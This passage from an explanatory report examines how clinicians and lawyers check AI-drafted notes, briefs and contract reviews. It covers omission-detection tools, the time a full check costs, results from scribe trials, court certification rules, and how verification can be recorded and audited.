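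The authors' commercial interest, through Composo, also matters because they designed the pipeline they recommend. But they released the 500 pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers, and they reported that the judge from their own product scored only 0.518 on omissions. Outside researchers can repeat the main test, though no independent group has yet labelled the omissions in it.

### Why the results changed on real notes

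The planted errors were useful for measuring detection, but they did not predict how often the software would flag real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods, with the same rules, on 261 notes from their census. The census panel had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no error of any kind in the other 174. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the notes with no error found. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

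The flag rules failed to transfer to real notes because the sound notes in the test set were unusually complete. The researchers had repaired those notes to match a fact list, but nobody had repaired the scribes' notes in this way. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing per real note, compared with 1.1 in the test set. The single prompt relied on sound notes scoring exactly 10. At least 90% did in the test set, but only 97 of the 174 real notes without a verified error did.

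Many of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The census panel was strict about what counted as an omission, so a note that passed could still lack something a doctor would want. The true false-alarm rates are probably lower than 22.4% and 44.2%, but nobody knows by how much. The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had omissions, and in 34 of them at least one fact it named appeared to match an omission the panel had verified. This is encouraging, but the researchers matched them by shared words, which is only a rough test.

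The effect on a clinic's workload is large. Suppose that 154 of every 1,000 notes have an omission, the share in the census:

| Method and rates used | Notes flagged | Flagged notes with an omission | Unflagged notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, test set | 61 | 38 (62%) | 116 of 939 (12%) |
| Single prompt, test set | 109 | 57 (52%) | 97 of 891 (11%) |
| Pipeline, real notes | 269 | 80 (30%) | 74 of 731 (10%) |
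| Single prompt, real notes | 505 | 131 (26%) | 23 of 495 (5%) |

Before any check, a note has a 15.4% chance of containing an omission. If the note passes the pipeline, the chance is still 10% or 12%, so the doctor still needs to do a coverage check. If it passes the single prompt, the chance is 5% at the real-note rates, but the prompt achieves this only by flagging half of all notes.

A clinic can choose a stricter rule for its own notes. If the single prompt flagged only scores below 8, it would catch 32.2% of the real notes with omissions and flag 5.2% of those without. These figures are probably too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured its performance on the same notes. The original rule's false-alarm rate also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A clinic would therefore need to set the cut-off using its own notes that people had carefully checked,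 and reset it after changing scribes.

### Facts that survive in the wrong place

Both methods almost completely fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose the allergy field is blank, but the plan says "avoided amoxicillin because of previous penicillin rash". The software checks whether the note records the allergy, finds it in the plan and doesn't flag the blank field.

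The test set had 57 omissions of this kind, in which the omitted fact was still stated in full elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them and the single prompt flagged four. In the wider collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases.

These omissions are usually less harmful than complete ones, since someone who reads the whole note can recover the fact. Some of these notes could reasonably be counted as sound. But for allergies, medicines and examination findings, where the fact appears affects who will see it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section but have not tested this. Until software does so, the reviewer should look in the allergy and medicine fields directly, even if the software reports that the facts are present.

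### Finding omissions in summaries of long records

A consultation produces a few dozen important facts, so software can check each one. A hospital stay can produce hundreds of sentences of notes, most of which do not belong in the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' past summaries to train software to identify the sentences that belong.

The researchers used notes from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical centre, 2.9 million sentences in all. A language model marked whether the clinician's own hospital-course summary reflected each sentence. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict those marks from the notes alone. For a new admission, the smaller model ranks the sentences by how likely a clinician is to include them. A language model checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100, and the software flags the uncovered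 ones as possible omissions.

Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries. They also reviewed ten from a comparison system that ranked the sentences with a language model instead of past summaries.

| Clinicians' verdict | OmitEHR (250 candidates) | Language-model ranking (250 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one confirmed an omission | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
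| Both confirmed an omission | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

The gap between 56.4% and 28.4% shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. When both clinicians rejected a candidate for the same reason, they nearly always considered the fact unimportant rather than already included in the summary. The software was therefore better at identifying missing facts than at deciding whether anyone needed them.

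Still, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. A reviewer who reads ten candidate omissions would find about three that both clinicians accept, which seems worth the effort for such a short list. Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the model.

The study measured how many candidates were real omissions. It did not measure how many omissions the software missed, which would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. The clinicians saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate, which may have influenced them. The researchers did not mix in facts that were already covered or plainly unimportant, so we don't know whether the clinicians would have wrongly accepted those too.

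If clinicians at a hospital habitually leave pending test results out of their summaries, software that learns from those summaries will rank such results low and rarely suggest them. Reviewers therefore still need to write their own list of facts before they look at the software's suggestions.

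## How long checking takes and what it leaves of the time saved

Software can flag facts that may be missing from a draft, but someone still has to compare the draft with its source. An AI draft saves time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the document by hand. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, similarly argues that anyone impressed by how fast a model writes also has to count the time and staff needed to verify the result.

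### A simple model

A full check consists of reading the draft, doing a support check on each statement, and reading the source for a coverage check:

checking time = (words in draft ÷ reading speed) + (statements × minutes per support check) + (words in source ÷ reading speed)

An AI draft still saves time after checking only if this total is less than the time saved in drafting. Correcting the errors takes additional time, which the examples below leave out. The examples assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute, about the rate that *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* used to estimate how long doctors need to read AI notes.

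### A 15-minute consultation

Suppose a doctor and a patient talk for 15 minutes at 150 words a minute, producing a 2,250-word transcript. The scribe drafts a 200-word note with 29 statements, and each support check takes 10 seconds with the transcript open. These figures are all assumptions, although 29 is the average number of sentences in the notes that Asgari's group checked.

| Task | Calculation | Minutes |
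|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 200 ÷ 240 | 0.8 |
| Support check | 29 × 10 seconds | 4.8 |
| Coverage check | 2,250 ÷ 240 | 9.4 |
| Total | | 15.0 |

The full check takes as long as the consultation did, which is much longer than writing a note by hand. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians in the comparison group of a recent trial took 4 minutes 22 seconds per note before the trial began. Even if a draft saved all of that time, a doctor who checked it in full would lose more than ten minutes overall.

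### A brief with 40 citations

Checking an 8,000-word brief with 40 citations might take a lawyer about 15 hours. If it takes 2 minutes to confirm that each case exists under its citation and 15 minutes to read the relevant part of the judgment, the citations take 40 × 17 = 680 minutes, or 11.3 hours. Those two times are guesses, because there seem to be no published measurements of how long citation checks take. Reading the brief adds about half an hour, and searching for adverse authority might add three hours.

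However, a lawyer who writes the brief without AI also has to find and read the cases. If the whole job would take 30 hours, the AI draft saves about half of that even after a full check. But a specialist who could write the brief in 12 hours from familiar cases would spend longer than that checking an AI draft that cited 40 unfamiliar ones.

Liu and colleagues point out that the checking burden on courts is also growing, because courts receive more filings and each filing cites more authorities. If the number of filings and the number of citations per filing each rose by 20%, a court would have 44% more citations to check.

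### A set of 2,600 contracts

The company purchase described earlier involved 2,600 contracts, and the AI tool reported a change-of-control clause in 600 of them. Assume that each contract has 10,000 words and takes 42 minutes to read, that checking a quoted clause takes 5 minutes, and that the searches for alternative wordings take 8 hours in total.

| Task | Full reading | Quoted clauses and a sample |
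|---|---|---|
| Check 600 quoted clauses | Included below | 50 hours |
| Search for other wordings | Not needed | 8 hours |
| Read contracts in full | 2,600 contracts, 1,806 hours | 150 contracts, 104 hours |
| Total | 1,806 hours | 162 hours |

Reading every contract in full would take one lawyer more than a year and make the tool almost unnecessary. Checking only the sample cuts the work by 91%, but as many as 40 missed clauses could remain among the 2,000 contracts reported as having none.

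Sampling saves the most time on large sets, since a sample of 150 would also be enough for 20,000 contracts. With only 200 contracts, the lawyers might as well read them all.

### Measured times for clinical notes

Researchers have timed doctors using scribes, but mostly let the doctors decide how much to review. *For the record*, citing studies by Biro's group and by Foo and colleagues, reports that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. That is about as long as the UCLA physicians took to write a note without a scribe. If both figures applied to the same doctors, the draft would save no time. They may not, because clinicians in a simulation have never met the patient and may be new to the software. The review also reports that few studies measure the editing burden.

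Two small studies observed clinicians directly. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine family doctors in Toronto as each saw four actors playing patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, watched nine experienced scribe users in Singapore during 169 real consultations.

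| Study | What the researchers timed | Minutes without a scribe | Minutes with a scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Typing | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Murray and colleagues | From the end of the conversation to the saved note | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Murray and colleagues | Whole encounter | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | All work at the computer | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | Total time per patient | 13.7 | 13.2 |

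Murray and colleagues report that scribes reduced documentation time by 69%. That time includes typing, handwriting and pasting the note, but not reading it. The doctors typed much less during the visit but spent almost a minute longer finishing the note afterwards, probably because they had to review it. Neither that increase nor the small fall in total time was statistically significant. Every doctor saw the same patients in the same order, so differences between the cases may have affected the results.

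Tan and colleagues did count the time spent reviewing, editing and transferring the note, so their 15% reduction is a better estimate of the net saving. But the clinicians chose which clinic sessions to compare, and the total time per patient did not change significantly.

The UCLA trial, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), was larger and randomised. It assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. The average time per note fell by 41 seconds with a scribe called Nabla and by 18 seconds without a scribe. Nabla's estimated effect was a 9.5% reduction (95% confidence interval, 1.8% to 17.2%). The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX, made no significant difference.

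Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits, which lowered its average effect across all visits. If the whole 23-second difference came from the visits where they used it, the scribe saved about 78 seconds in each.

Other large studies also found modest savings:

- A later randomised trial found that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. This appears to be the trial of 66 clinicians described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*.
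- *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. It was not a randomised trial, and one of the investigators called the reductions "modest" in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*.
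- In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent 73 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during the shift but 9 more seconds after it.

Reported time savings vary a lot around the average. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one physician reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another found the tool far less helpful than expected. *For the record* found that studies with financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently than independent studies did.

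These savings were measured after clinicians had done as much review as they chose to, which was not a full check. With a scribe, Tan's clinicians spent 4.5 minutes on all their computer work for a consultation that lasted 10.9 minutes on average. At the speeds assumed above, just reading the transcript would take nearly seven minutes. The clinicians had been in the room and may not have needed the transcript, but Tan and colleagues did not count the errors left in the finished notes. Lukac and colleagues asked physicians how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the typical answer was "occasionally", but the survey could not count the errors physicians missed. The trials therefore do not show that a thoroughly checked note saves time.

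### Drafted replies to patients

Replies to patients' messages are much shorter than notes, but it is no clearer that AI drafts save time on them. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found that those with AI drafts spent longer reading and just as long replying, and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real use, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

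In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a Dartmouth study presented in July 2026, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues estimated how much editing AI drafts would need from a clinician. They collected 146,000 exchanges from one hospital system, using most to train models and a small set for testing. They compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, counting sentences found only in the draft as deletions and those found only in the clinician's reply as additions.

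By this measure, the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was 24%, so much of the editing reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the model.

Some of the differences do matter. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but only 2% of drafts from the smaller models without special instructions or training. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

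The Dartmouth announcement warns that editing may take longer than writing a reply from scratch, but the study did not measure editing times, which the team has left for future work. The number of edits is only a rough substitute for time, because deleting an unnecessary sentence takes a second, while realising that the reply should ask about pregnancy takes clinical thought. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when clinicians have to change less than 30% of the content.

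### What changes the result

A doctor who has just finished a consultation can remember most of it without reading the transcript. Suppose the doctor spends one minute writing a short fact list, 0.8 minutes reading the draft against it, and 15 seconds searching the transcript for each of six doubtful statements. The check would take 3.3 minutes, about one minute less than writing the note. If each search took 30 seconds, the check would take 4.8 minutes and save no time.

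The time saved can look larger than it is when people whose time is not counted do part of the checking, as specialists did in the Home Office asylum pilot.

Software that confirmed every citation in the example brief would save at most 80 of the 680 minutes, because most of the time is spent reading judgments. Software can also add work. If the single-prompt checker from the previous section flagged half of all notes and each flag made the doctor read a 2,250-word transcript, checking the flags would take an average of 4.7 minutes per note, longer than writing one. The pipeline's flags include the missing fact, so checking them would take an average of only about 8 seconds per note (30 seconds for each of the 27% of notes flagged), but the pipeline catches fewer omissions.

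The lawyer could rank the cases by risk and spend 15 minutes on each of the ten that the argument depends on, and 5 minutes on the cited passage in each of the other 30. Reading would then take 5 hours instead of 10. The lawyer would still open every case, but might miss a qualification outside the cited passage in one of the other 30.

To decide whether a check is worth its time, the reviewer can compare its cost with the expected cost of the errors it would catch. A check pays if:

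average cost of an error > time per check ÷ (probability of an error × share of errors caught)

In tests by Liu and colleagues, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were false. If a 2-minute lookup of each citation catches every false one, the lookups save time on average when dealing with a missed false citation would take more than 2 ÷ 0.0657 ≈ 30 minutes. At 1.23%, the lowest rate they found, the threshold is under three hours. Answering a judge's questions about an invented case could easily take longer than that, so a lawyer has no good reason to skip the lookups.

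Reading a consultation transcript is harder to justify. In the census by Fox and colleagues, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. If a 9.4-minute reading caught every omission, it would be worthwhile only if catching the average omission were worth more than about an hour of the reader's time. Catching a missing allergy could be worth far more, but many omissions have almost no effect. It therefore makes sense to check allergies and medicines in every note and save full readings for complicated consultations or for a sample.

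### Whether full checking cancels the benefit

Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, told TechTarget that the time saved by scribes "has now been replaced with the time that's required to review". *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in law, the verification-value paradox, in which a lawyer who has no evidence about where a tool fails must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. This assumes that any unchecked statement could contain a serious error.

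The case for selective checking depends on the remaining errors being rare, mostly minor and concentrated in places reviewers can predict. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool's results. But *From Process to Evidence* warns that a tool may do well on one task and badly on another, and its performance can change even when its version name stays the same. A firm would have to test the tool on its own kind of documents and repeat the test regularly.

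Incentives to check also differ between people. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI drafts because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. It does not measure how many lawyers check, and the large-firm cases show that the threat of penalties does not always ensure checking. A doctor who leaves an allergy out of a note saves time today, but the patient may be harmed years later. Andrews also worries that employers who expect scribes to make doctors faster will give doctors less time for review.

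The arithmetic supports Andrews's position for a full check of a consultation, but not for large sets of contracts, where checking a sample takes 1,644 fewer hours than reading every contract. Even if sampling leaves 40 clauses undiscovered, it saves 41 hours for each one, and full reading would miss some clauses too. Sampling is therefore the better choice if a missed clause costs less, on average, than 41 hours of a lawyer's time. The most valuable contracts still deserve a full reading, which takes 42 minutes per contract.

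## How to tell whether a draft was checked

A full check of a clinical note can take longer than writing the note, so people who sign AI drafts have a strong reason to skip part of the check. A supervisor, auditor or court can't tell from the finished document whether they skipped any of it, because an accurate note may come from a careful check or from a draft that had no errors.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

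Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who files a document in an American federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, existing law or a reasonable argument for extending it supports their case, as The National Law Review's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* explains. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn held in *Mercante v. Tarzia* that the rule requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. She found that a lawyer had violated it by citing an invented case but did not sanction him.

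Newer rules are more explicit. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and an accompanying opinion added a statement about authorities to the representations every signer makes. The New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt. The federal appeals court in Denver published a proposed human-verification rule in September 2026 and adopted its rule that November. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) describes the proposed version.

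| Rule | In force | What the filer certifies | Limited to what the filer knows or believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Yes | The law supports the arguments, or there is a reasonable case for extending it | Yes |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | From June 15, 2026 | The signer has read the document, and the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" | Not for these two statements |
| New York model rule | From June 1, 2026, where a court adopts it | Someone carefully reviewed the AI-assisted paper, and it contains nothing fabricated | No |
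| Denver appeals court, as proposed | From January 1, 2027 | A human verified the authorities, quotations, citations and legal analysis | Yes, after a reasonable inquiry |

A Florida signer claims to have read the document, but that could mean reading only the draft and none of its sources. The signer also vouches for the authorities, without claiming to have checked them. Under New York's model rule, the signer also certifies that a review took place, so a lawyer who reviewed nothing has made a false statement even if every citation is genuine. Neither rule requires the signer to record which sources they opened.

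Both rules also mainly address fabrications. Florida's rule covers "the legal authorities identified", so a brief could comply and still omit the decisive adverse case, although the separate duty to disclose such cases still applies. New York's definition of a "paper" excludes material offered as evidence, so the model rule may not cover some expert reports.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives advice about professional duties but does not define what a signature means. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) quotes it as requiring lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court, including checking citations and correcting errors of fact and law. An article in The National Law Review says the opinion is wrong to allow less verification of legal tools that the lawyer has found reliable. That allowance is at least easy to misuse,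 because a lawyer who rarely checks a tool's output will catch few of its mistakes and may conclude that it is reliable. An auditor should ask for the results of past checks instead of relying on how long the lawyer has used the tool.

Some courts require a separate statement. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California has had a disclosure and certification form for generative AI since January 2026, announced in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025). The Texas Supreme Court has proposed that signatories attest to a filing's accuracy, as LaRowe (2026) reports in *Texas Supreme Court Weighs New Rules To Tackle AI Misuse*. Florida, by contrast, barred its local courts from imposing their own AI certifications. In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge, asked the federal judiciary to add similar wording to Rule 11. Overley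 (2026) reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that federal work on AI rules in general had stalled by November.

A lawyer's assurance that they checked can also be false. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the defendant's lawyer admitted using AI but claimed to have checked the filings. Five filings cited at least 23 fabricated cases, and more than half of them were cited after the other side had raised the problem.

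### What official guidance asks of clinicians

Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents that affect the use of AI scribes, including 13 that address scribes directly. In those 13, review by a clinician is the central safeguard, but the documents describe it in different ways:

- The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".
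- Ontario's privacy commissioner wants someone to review the text for accuracy before it enters the record. The software should flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure.
- Shared Health Manitoba wants a label on each note with the name of the scribe that generated it.

"Complete" implies a coverage check, while a clinician could arguably satisfy "reviewed for accuracy" with a support check alone. Manitoba's label identifies the software but doesn't show whether anyone checked the note.

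Atiku found that the guidance rarely specifies how long a review should take or what evidence it should leave. It also doesn't settle whether the clinician should check the draft against memory, the transcript or the audio. Atiku uses the title phrase "drafting fiction" to mean treating AI text as provisional until a clinician approves it. This is a safeguard only if the clinician has the means to review the text properly. Atiku selected and coded the documents alone, and the study can't show whether clinicians follow them.

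A doctor who glances at a note and one who replays the recording could both claim to have reviewed the note. An organisation therefore has to set its own standard for checking, including which source reviewers must use, before it can judge whether a draft was checked.

### What doctors say they do

In August 2025, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Of the 141 who used an AI scribe, 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always, and 32% said they found errors often or always. When asked how many notes they corrected, 41% said nearly all and 16% said a tenth or fewer.

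The doctors who corrected nearly all their notes outnumbered those who often found errors, so at least 9% of users corrected nearly every note without often finding what they call an error. Some of their corrections were presumably stylistic.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many users edit their drafts, but weak evidence that they check them against the consultation. The published results cover how often doctors made corrections but not what they compared the notes with. The 16% who correct few notes may have excellent drafts or may barely read them, and their answers can't show which, because a doctor who misses an omission can't report it. The doctors were also volunteers from an online network, 86% of the users had the same product, and nobody verified their answers.

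### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who accepted responsibility | Whether that person opened the source, or even read the draft |
| Time the document was open | That a very short review was incomplete | What the person did during a long one |
| Number of edits | That someone changed the text | Whether the changes corrected errors |
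| Log of the source opened for each citation | That someone opened each judgment, if the log is genuine | Whether they understood it |
| Sampled recheck against the source | How many errors remain in signed documents | Whether the reviewer or a good draft deserves the credit |
| Planted errors | What share of such errors reviewers catch | How they do with other errors, or when they don't expect a test |

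At 240 words a minute, a 200-word note takes 50 seconds to read. If the software shows that a doctor signed it after 15 seconds, the doctor almost certainly did not read it all. A signature after four minutes is much weaker evidence of whether the doctor read the note, because the doctor may have been on the telephone with it open. A log of whether anyone opened the transcript is more useful, although a doctor who signs straight after the visit may have checked the note from memory without opening the transcript.

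**Edits.** The number of drafts signed without edits doesn't show how many were read. Suppose doctors sign 60 of 100 drafts unchanged. If 60 needed no changes, the doctors may have read all 100 carefully. If only 50 needed none, they may have read 80, left 40 of those unchanged, and signed the remaining 20 drafts without reading them. A rise in unedited notes could mean that the software has improved or that the doctors have stopped reading.

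A large number of edits doesn't prove that a draft was checked, because they may all be stylistic. The wide differences in editing between physicians in the Davis pilot therefore don't show who checked better. An auditor learns more by reading the edits than by counting them. For example, if a doctor added "penicillin: rash" to a draft that did not mention allergies, the information must have come from outside the draft.

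A database's automatic record that a lawyer opened a judgment is stronger evidence than a list of sources the lawyer typed afterwards. Even a sworn list can be wrong, as the lists in *Lacey* were. A saved copy of the judgment with the passage marked is better still, because another person can check it in a few minutes.

In a sampled recheck, someone other than the original reviewer picks signed documents at random and compares them with their sources, looking for both unsupported statements and omissions. The sources must still exist, so a clinic that deletes its transcripts at signing has to choose the sample beforehand. It should also keep the AI's original drafts. Suppose an auditor examines 50 notes and finds 20 errors in the drafts, of which the doctors corrected 12. Without the drafts, the auditor would find only the eight errors left in the signed notes and couldn't tell that the doctors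 had caught 60% of them all.

Planted errors are safest in practice documents, like the briefs suggested earlier for law firms, because one in a real clinical note could harm a patient if the reviewer missed it. However, people may read more carefully in an exercise. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches six of ten planted omissions, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 31% to 83%.

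### Two short verification records

A verification record should be short enough for people to complete and specific enough for someone else to test. For the bladder-infection note, the doctor's record could be:

> Dr Patel checked this draft on Thursday at 14:20 against memory and the full transcript, comparing allergies, medicines, negative findings, examination, diagnosis, plan and follow-up advice. Dr Patel added the penicillin rash (line 5) and deleted the abdominal examination because this was a telephone call.

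A later reader who has the original draft can confirm that Dr Patel made both corrections. The corrections are good evidence of a check, since they would be hard to make from the draft alone. For everything left unchanged, the reader has only the doctor's word that it was checked. If the record said "no changes needed", nobody could test any of the entry without the transcript. The reader also can't rule out a transcription error, because the doctor did not listen to the audio.

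If each record took 20 seconds to write, a doctor who sees 28 patients a day would spend about nine minutes a day on them, a large part of the 22 minutes a day that scribes saved in one randomised trial. Software could fill in the name, the time and whether the doctor opened the transcript, so the doctor would type only the corrections.

The record for a brief needs an entry for each authority. Two entries for the corrected roofing brief could be:

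| Authority | Opened | Quotation | What the court decided | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teller*, 240 S.R. 310 | K. Lund, June 3, copy saved | Corrected, now matches page 316 | Time runs from when a careful owner would have found the defect | Nothing negative on June 3 |
| *Garrow* (adverse) | K. Lund, June 3, copy saved | None used | No claims more than ten years after completion | Nothing negative on June 3 |

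Lund adds two lines below the table: "Searched as the builder for time limits and hidden defects. Found *Garrow*, disclosed on page 4" and "Version checked: June 3, 16:10."

A later reader can open the saved copy of *Teller*, turn to page 316 and test the entry. The reader can also see that the record does not cover any citation in the filed brief that has no entry or that someone added after 16:10. The reader can't conclude that Lund understood *Teller* correctly, or that *Garrow* is the only adverse case. At a minute per entry, recording the checks for a brief with 40 citations would take 40 minutes, compared with more than 11 hours for the checks themselves.

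Rovini also recommends a documented sign-off by a supervisor. The sign-off is much more useful if the supervisor lists the judgments they personally opened, because otherwise it shows only that a second person signed.

### Whether such records become a formality

People who have to fill in a form for every document may start copying the previous entry or ticking every box at the end of the day. Lawyers have objected to certification rules on similar grounds. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), the federal appeals court in New Orleans dropped a proposed AI certification in June 2024 after many lawyers commented that they were already responsible for accuracy. The National Law Review article on disclosure rules argues that certifications add practically nothing to Rule 11 and do not change lawyers' behaviour. It cites more than 1,500 American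 cases of AI hallucinations in three years, over 650 of them from 2026.

Those totals don't prove that certification has no effect, because lawyers' use of AI also grew and the article does not compare courts with and without the requirement. But the objection is plausible. In the notice announcing its decision, the New Orleans court reminded lawyers to check their filings but cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals instead of one about attorney discipline. The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) reports that the error stayed online for more than two years and that a large law firm repeated it in an analysis. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake, but anyone who opened the cited rule would have noticed it.

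Rechecking a sample is the best answer to the objection because it tests the document rather than the paperwork. Even a perfectly completed form does not help a doctor whose signed note still omits the allergy. A recheck can also expose false entries, such as one that places Lund's quotation on page 316 when it is not there.

The sample for each reviewer can be fairly small if serious errors are common. If 20% of a doctor's signed notes contain one, rechecking five gives a 67% chance of finding at least one such note (1 − 0.8⁵), and rechecking ten gives an 89% chance. If only 5% of notes contain one, rechecking ten gives a 40% chance, so the clinic would have to combine results from several doctors or months.

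Rechecks can become a formality too if the second person only confirms that the record is complete. To prevent this, the rechecker should write a fact list from the source before opening either the signed document or the record. If an office has time for a detailed record of every document or regular rechecks of a few, but not both, it should choose the rechecks.
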